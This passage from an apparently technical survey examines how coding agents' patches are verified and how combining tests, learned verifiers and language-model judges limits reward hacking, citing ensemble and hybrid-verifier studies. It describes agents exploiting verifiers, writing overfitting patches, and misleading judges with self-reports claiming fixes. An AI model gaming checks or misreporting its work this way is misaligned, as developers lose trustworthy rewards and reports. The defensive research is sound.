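In three of the runs, the system discarded tests that failed on the reference fix before they reached the judge. The judge was still wrong on 16 of the 42 verdicts that Rajan could check. All 16 errors involved a test that accepted both patches. Such a test does not penalize correct patches, but it leaves the weakness open while the developer believes it is closed. In the run without this filter, the judge reported seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

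The software that managed the repairs also had faults. One of them gave the three filtered runs the wrong targets without raising an error, because 19 of the 20 stored patches differed from those Rajan had verified. The first version of Rajan's paper reported that nine of eleven tasks were repaired, but he withdrew that result after running the tests.

Running every new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch would have caught the judge's 30 errors. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) adds further checks. Each change to a verifier must pass a review, known legitimate solutions must still succeed, and a new solver that has not seen the verifier must still be able to complete the task. Rajan reports that this process cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

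Revising a judge's instructions can also make the judge worse. The Qwen team refined a prompt for an agent that judges whole software projects, and measured how often the agent picked the best of up to four candidates. Its accuracy rose from 57.9% with the first refined version to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% when the team added more detailed rules. Even with the fourth version, the agent's picks fell slightly further short of the best candidate's test score than with the first, by an average of 0.089 compared with 0.086.

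A behaviour monitor has no reference fix to test new patterns on, so developers could keep a set of records that people have labelled as honest or hacked, add recent ones from the current agent, and test each new pattern on the set before using it in training. They would also need to rescore earlier attempts with the updated monitor. Otherwise, a higher hack rate after an update could simply mean that the monitor now catches hacks it used to miss.

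## Combining several assessors

Developers can also make exploitation harder by adding assessors, so that a wrong patch has to get past several. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the assessors make the same mistakes.

### Three assessors that must all accept

Suppose three assessors each accept 90% of correct patches and 20% of overfitting ones, like the single invented assessor in the first section, and a developer keeps a patch only if all three accept it. If they make their mistakes independently, an overfitting patch gets past all three 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the agent can write only wrong patches for a bug, at least one of ten tries gets past all three assessors 7.7% of the time, compared with 89% for a single assessor.

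Now suppose that 5% of overfitting patches fool all three assessors for a common reason, perhaps because the mistake appears only on a kind of input that none of them considers. Each assessor still misses 20% of overfitting patches in total, so it misses about 15.8% of the others. The share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%

and ten tries succeed 42% of the time. A developer who measured each assessor separately would find the same error rates in both cases.

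The next table extends the example to other numbers of assessors, assuming that false rejects are independent.

| Assessors that must all accept | Correct patches accepted | Overfitting patches accepted, independent misses | Overfitting patches accepted, 5% shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 81% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 5.0% |

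When the assessors miss some of the same overfitting patches, acceptance by three assessors multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 13.6, but acceptance by four multiplies them by only 13.0. This is because the fourth assessor rejects another tenth of the correct patches and catches almost no additional overfitting ones. A majority rule, under which two of three assessors must accept, keeps more of the correct patches (97%) but also accepts 11% of the overfitting ones.

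The three assessors offer less protection when their joint verdict is used as a training reward. By the formula for the ideal trained policy, an agent trained at b = 0.2 writes an accepted wrong patch for a hard bug 97% of the time against one assessor, 89% against three with shared misses, and 54% against three with independent misses. At b = 0.1, all three figures are above 99%. In the shared case, training also raises the proportion of the agent's wrong patches that exploit the common weakness from 5% to about 93%.

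### Averaging and the effective number of assessors

When assessors return scores, developers often average them instead of requiring unanimity. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses what averaging removes by splitting each score into the answer's true quality, an offset shared by all answers to the same task, and an error that varies between answers. The offset cannot change which answer scores highest, so only the varying error can distort the selection.

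Let J be the number of assessors and r the average correlation between their errors. If every assessor's error has the same variance, averaging divides that variance by the effective number of assessors:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

If the assessors' errors are independent, r is 0 and four assessors count as four. With r = 0.5, they count as 4/2.5, or 1.6. Adding more assessors of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

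Afrin and Shihab then consider best-of-n selection. If K candidates compete on their average score, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality, because selection favours errors that happen to be positive. Leaving the offset aside, they prove that the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v · log K)

Here v measures the spread of the average's error, and it equals the variance of that error when errors are normally distributed. The bound grows slowly with K, rising by a factor of about 1.7 when K goes from 10 to 1,000 candidates.

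The bound also gives a way to measure the benefit of extra assessors. Four assessors with r = 0.5 have the same bound at 256 candidates as one assessor has at 32. Four independent assessors would have that bound at about a million candidates.

These results assume that very large errors are rare, as they are under a normal distribution. An occasional extreme score, like the one in the example about choosing among 32 candidates, can violate that assumption. The guarantee extends to an agent that adapts its candidates to earlier scores only if the errors continue to meet this condition as it adapts. Afrin and Shihab say that the guarantee does not cover training in which the condition fails, and that case matters most for a reward.

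The effective number also doesn't determine how often all the assessors fail at once. In the three-assessor example, the correlation between two assessors' misses is 0.21, which gives an effective number of 2.1. But with the same miss rates and correlations, the share of overfitting patches that all three miss could be anywhere from 0 to 7.4%. Afrin and Shihab cite a general proof of this by Josef Chen. A developer who accepts a patch only when every assessor accepts it therefore has to count joint misses directly.

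### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three assessors all give a patch 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.3 with all three assessors overrating it by 0.6. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab's proof generalizes this example: adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every assessor's error leaves the scores unchanged.

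Disagreement between assessors measures the part of their error that averaging removes. If all the assessors have the same error variance, that variance equals their expected disagreement plus the error variance of their average. The table shows both parts for four assessors whose individual error variance is 1.

| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Error variance left in the average |
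|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

As the assessors' errors become more alike, the assessors agree more and their average score becomes less accurate. Disagreement still helps find patches on which one assessor has made a mistake that the others haven't. But a developer who sends only disputed patches to a human reviewer will miss those that every assessor wrongly accepted.

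Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a reviewer's judgement or a test suite that none of the assessors used. That evidence can also be wrong. If a developer treats one stronger judge as the truth, any random error in that judge makes all the other assessors appear wrong in the same direction, which looks exactly like a shared error. In a simulation where the true error variance of the assessors' average was 0.625, using one noisy reference raised the estimate to 1.626. Combining two references with independent errors brought it back to 0.623. For patches, held-back tests and human reviewers would probably make a better pair than two language models.

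### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured real reward models, which are models trained to score answers, usually from people's preferences. Four of them, built on three families of language model, had an effective number of only about 1.5. When choosing from 32 candidate answers, using all four models instead of one reduced how much the score overstated the chosen answer's quality by about a third for one generator and almost half for another. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%, respectively.

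The reference in that test was another reward model, so the 1.5 could be too high or too low. Random errors in the reference would make the panel's errors look more correlated than they were, while errors it shared with the panel would hide some of the correlation.

A second test used school mathematics problems, which have answers that a program can check. A small model wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one was correct for 44 of them. The best single reward model, chosen on separate data, picked a correct answer for 9 problems. A plain average of five models did so for 12, and taking the lowest of the five scores did so for 13. None of the more elaborate rules was reliably better than the average. (The counts are calculated from published rates.)

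The five-model average was also better than a typical single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), but it missed most of the available correct answers. The generator solved only 3% of the problems on a single try, so these results may not carry over to stronger agents.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to include programming exercises, but their generator failed every test suite, which left nothing to compare. They therefore have no effective number for patch assessors. The closest figure they cite comes from Guneet Kohli, who found that nine leading language-model judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes.

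### Earlier experiments with ensembles

Researchers have tested ensembles by extending the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which small "proxy" reward models imitated a large "gold" one. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6 billion. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve given in the first section, d(α − βd). For reinforcement learning, it followed

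d(α − β log d)

with different constants. This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using at most 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it was more than a convenient fit.

A larger proxy made the decline later or smaller, mainly by lowering β, and more training data also helped. A larger policy did not reach its peak noticeably earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not transfer to real settings, partly because reward models are substantially correlated. A proxy that shares the gold model's mistakes will look more accurate than it is.

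*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeats this set-up with five proxies instead of one. The proxies share a pretrained base and training data, and differ only in random seed. The paper compares three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This invented example uses three assessors and subtracts half the variance.

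| Patch | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, fools one assessor | 0.99, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Wrong, fools all three | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

If the first two patches are the only candidates, the mean selects the wrong one and the two cautious rules select the correct one. When the third patch is added, all three rules select it.

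In the experiments with best-of-n, the gold score did not decline under either cautious rule, even with 12,500 candidates. It did decline under the mean rule when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered final performance.

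In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

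When summarizing online posts, summaries chosen with one reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data scored these comparisons. Ensembles also helped when a separately developed language model did the scoring, but its scores showed more decline during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

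Some hacks persisted even with the most diverse ensembles. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Combining the reward models could not prevent these changes because every model in the ensemble gave them higher scores.

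The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the runs by Coste and colleagues, much of the error came from label flips and random seeds, and such errors differ between models. The gold model that judged the results had also produced the labels, so mistakes in people's preferences could not appear. Eisenstein and colleagues used data and judges that allowed shared mistakes to appear, and they found some. An overfitting patch that tests consistently miss is more like these shared mistakes.

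Later work mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods in which several scoring heads share one network, small add-on weights turn one model into several, or developers average several models' weights into one model. However, assessors that share more of a network have fewer opportunities to make different mistakes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that any single learned check is open to attack and that developers must defend it or combine it with others. The experiments above support combining checks only when the added checks fail on different outputs.

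### Tests and a learned verifier on repository issues

Developers can combine assessors that work in different ways. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) paired an execution-based verifier with an execution-free one to choose among 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified.

The execution-based verifier first runs the project's existing tests and eliminates patches that break more old behaviour than the others do. A second agent then writes about ten new tests for the issue, and each remaining patch scores one point for every test it passes. The execution-free verifier reads the repair agent's record and patch and returns a score between 0 and 1, as SWE-RM does.

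The hybrid keeps only the patches that the execution-free verifier ranks highest, then adds the two scores. Because the execution-free score is at most 1, it mainly breaks ties. If two patches each pass seven tests, the one with the higher execution-free score ranks higher, but neither can outrank a patch that passes eight.

| Method of choosing | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
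| Execution-free verifier | 42.8% |
| Execution-based verifier | 43.7% |
| Execution-free verifier and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4% |

The two verifiers gained 8.4 and 9.3 points separately, and the hybrid gained 16.6, close to the sum, which suggests that the verifiers often succeeded on different issues. Part of the gain, though, came from breaking ties. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the best correct patch from the best incorrect one, so many patches tied, and any reasonably accurate tie-breaker would have helped.

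Each verifier also had a weakness that the other could offset. For some issues, up to 10% of the generated tests favoured a wrong patch over a correct one. Adding points from the generated tests only for patches that the execution-free verifier ranked highly raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because it limited the effect of these misleading tests.

The agent's account of its own work could mislead the execution-free verifier. In one example, the verifier accepted a wrong patch while attending most to the agent's claims to have fixed the issue and handled the edge cases. But the account also contained useful evidence, because a version that Jain and colleagues trained to see only the patch did worse, at 37.6%. Such claims cannot affect the results of running the patch against tests.

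This experiment covers only selection. Shum and colleagues note that earlier work on combining the two kinds of verifier also focused on selection, and their own verifiers A and B show that selection results can reveal little about training. An agent trained on the hybrid score would be rewarded for any patch that passed the generated tests and came with a convincing record.

### Mixed assessors as rewards

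Some evidence comes from training on mixed rewards. SWE-RM's agents did best when their reward combined test results with the verifier's score, and Cao and He's critic helped most when its influence depended on its agreement with the tests.

*Agent World Model* (2026) compares three rewards for agents that use software tools in artificial environments, a different task from patch repair. A language-model judge that saw only the agent's record was the least effective. A program that checked the final state of the environment did better, but it rejected some valid work when the environment had faults. A language-model judge that saw both the agent's record and the program's report of what had changed gave the best results at all model sizes.

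This design combines evidence before the verdict, so it avoids the problem with an all-must-accept rule, which lets any assessor veto correct work. However, it leaves the repair agent with only one judge to exploit. The researchers had judges assess the same 100 records five times each, and the most consistent judge, GPT-5.1, had a reward flip rate of 9.2%. Such consistency is desirable in a reward, but repeated verdicts from one model are an extreme case of correlated assessors. If the model makes the same error on a record each time, five verdicts provide little more evidence than one.

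The repair to Gaia2's verifier shows that a second check need not be very different from the first to help. Froger and colleagues observed the exploit on search tasks, where a successful run needs only one action that changes anything, so a single overloaded message could decide the verdict. The style check that stopped it did not depend on the task. It seems to have used a language model too, but the model had to answer a different question. However, the researchers designed this check after seeing the exploit, so its success is only weak evidence of how well a second check chosen in advance would work.

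### Which assessors have different information

Two assessors can differ in model, prompt and method and still rely on the same evidence of correctness. The table compares the main kinds of assessor by the evidence they use.

| Assessor | Source of evidence | Wrong patches it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own tests | Expected outputs for chosen inputs | Those wrong only on other inputs |
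| Verifier trained on test results | Which past patches passed their tests | Those wrong in ways that tests rarely check |
| Existing tests of old behaviour | What the project did before | Those wrong only in the new behaviour |
| Newly generated tests | A model's reading of the issue | Those based on the same misreading |
| Language-model judge | A model's reading of the issue and the code | Those based on the same misreading, or that look convincing |
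| Checks for tampering | A list of forbidden actions | Those that overfit without tampering |
| Comparison with the agent's other patches | Differences in output | Those whose mistake every attempt shares |

The first two rows overlap the most. SWE-RM, Cao and He's critic, and apparently the execution-free verifier in *R2E-Gym* were all trained on labels from test results. Combining one of them with the task's tests therefore adds a second method of judging patches but not a second source of labels.

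Such a verifier can still help because tests vary in quality from issue to issue. If thorough tests catch a certain mistake on some issues, the verifier may learn to detect it on issues where the tests are thin. It is much less likely to detect a mistake that tests rarely catch on any issue. A misleading record could also fool the verifier without affecting the tests, or the reverse, so the two can make different errors on hacks and still share errors on ordinary overfitting.

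Generated tests are a more independent source, but less so when the test writer resembles the agent. In the hybrid experiment, the agent that repaired the code and the agent that wrote the tests started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and learned by imitating Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If an issue is ambiguous, they may well misinterpret it in the same way, so that the tests accept an incorrect patch. Jain and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. Existing project tests do not have this problem, because people wrote them before the issue was resolved.

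A developer can measure shared errors by running every assessor on the same set of wrong patches and counting those that all of them accept. In the three-assessor example, all three would accept one or two of 200 wrong patches if their errors were independent, and about eleven if they shared an error on 5% of the patches. The labels marking each patch as correct or wrong need to come from people or from tests that no assessor learned from. If the task's own tests supplied the labels, every overfitting patch would be labeled correct, and the count would omit the shared misses.

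The count also needs repeating during training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about the policy's answers as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the reward models' pretraining differed. The policy had been trained against one reward model, and the others did not share all of its mistakes. Disagreement from an assessor outside the reward is therefore a useful warning.

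Suppose the developer in the example trains the agent on two of the three assessors and holds out the third. On hard bugs, every patch the fully trained agent writes is wrong, but both training assessors accept it. The third assessor rejects about 27% of these patches. It would reject only 10% if they were all correct, so the higher rate suggests that some are wrong. An agent trained on all three would write only patches that all three accept, so the developer would get no warning from their verdicts.
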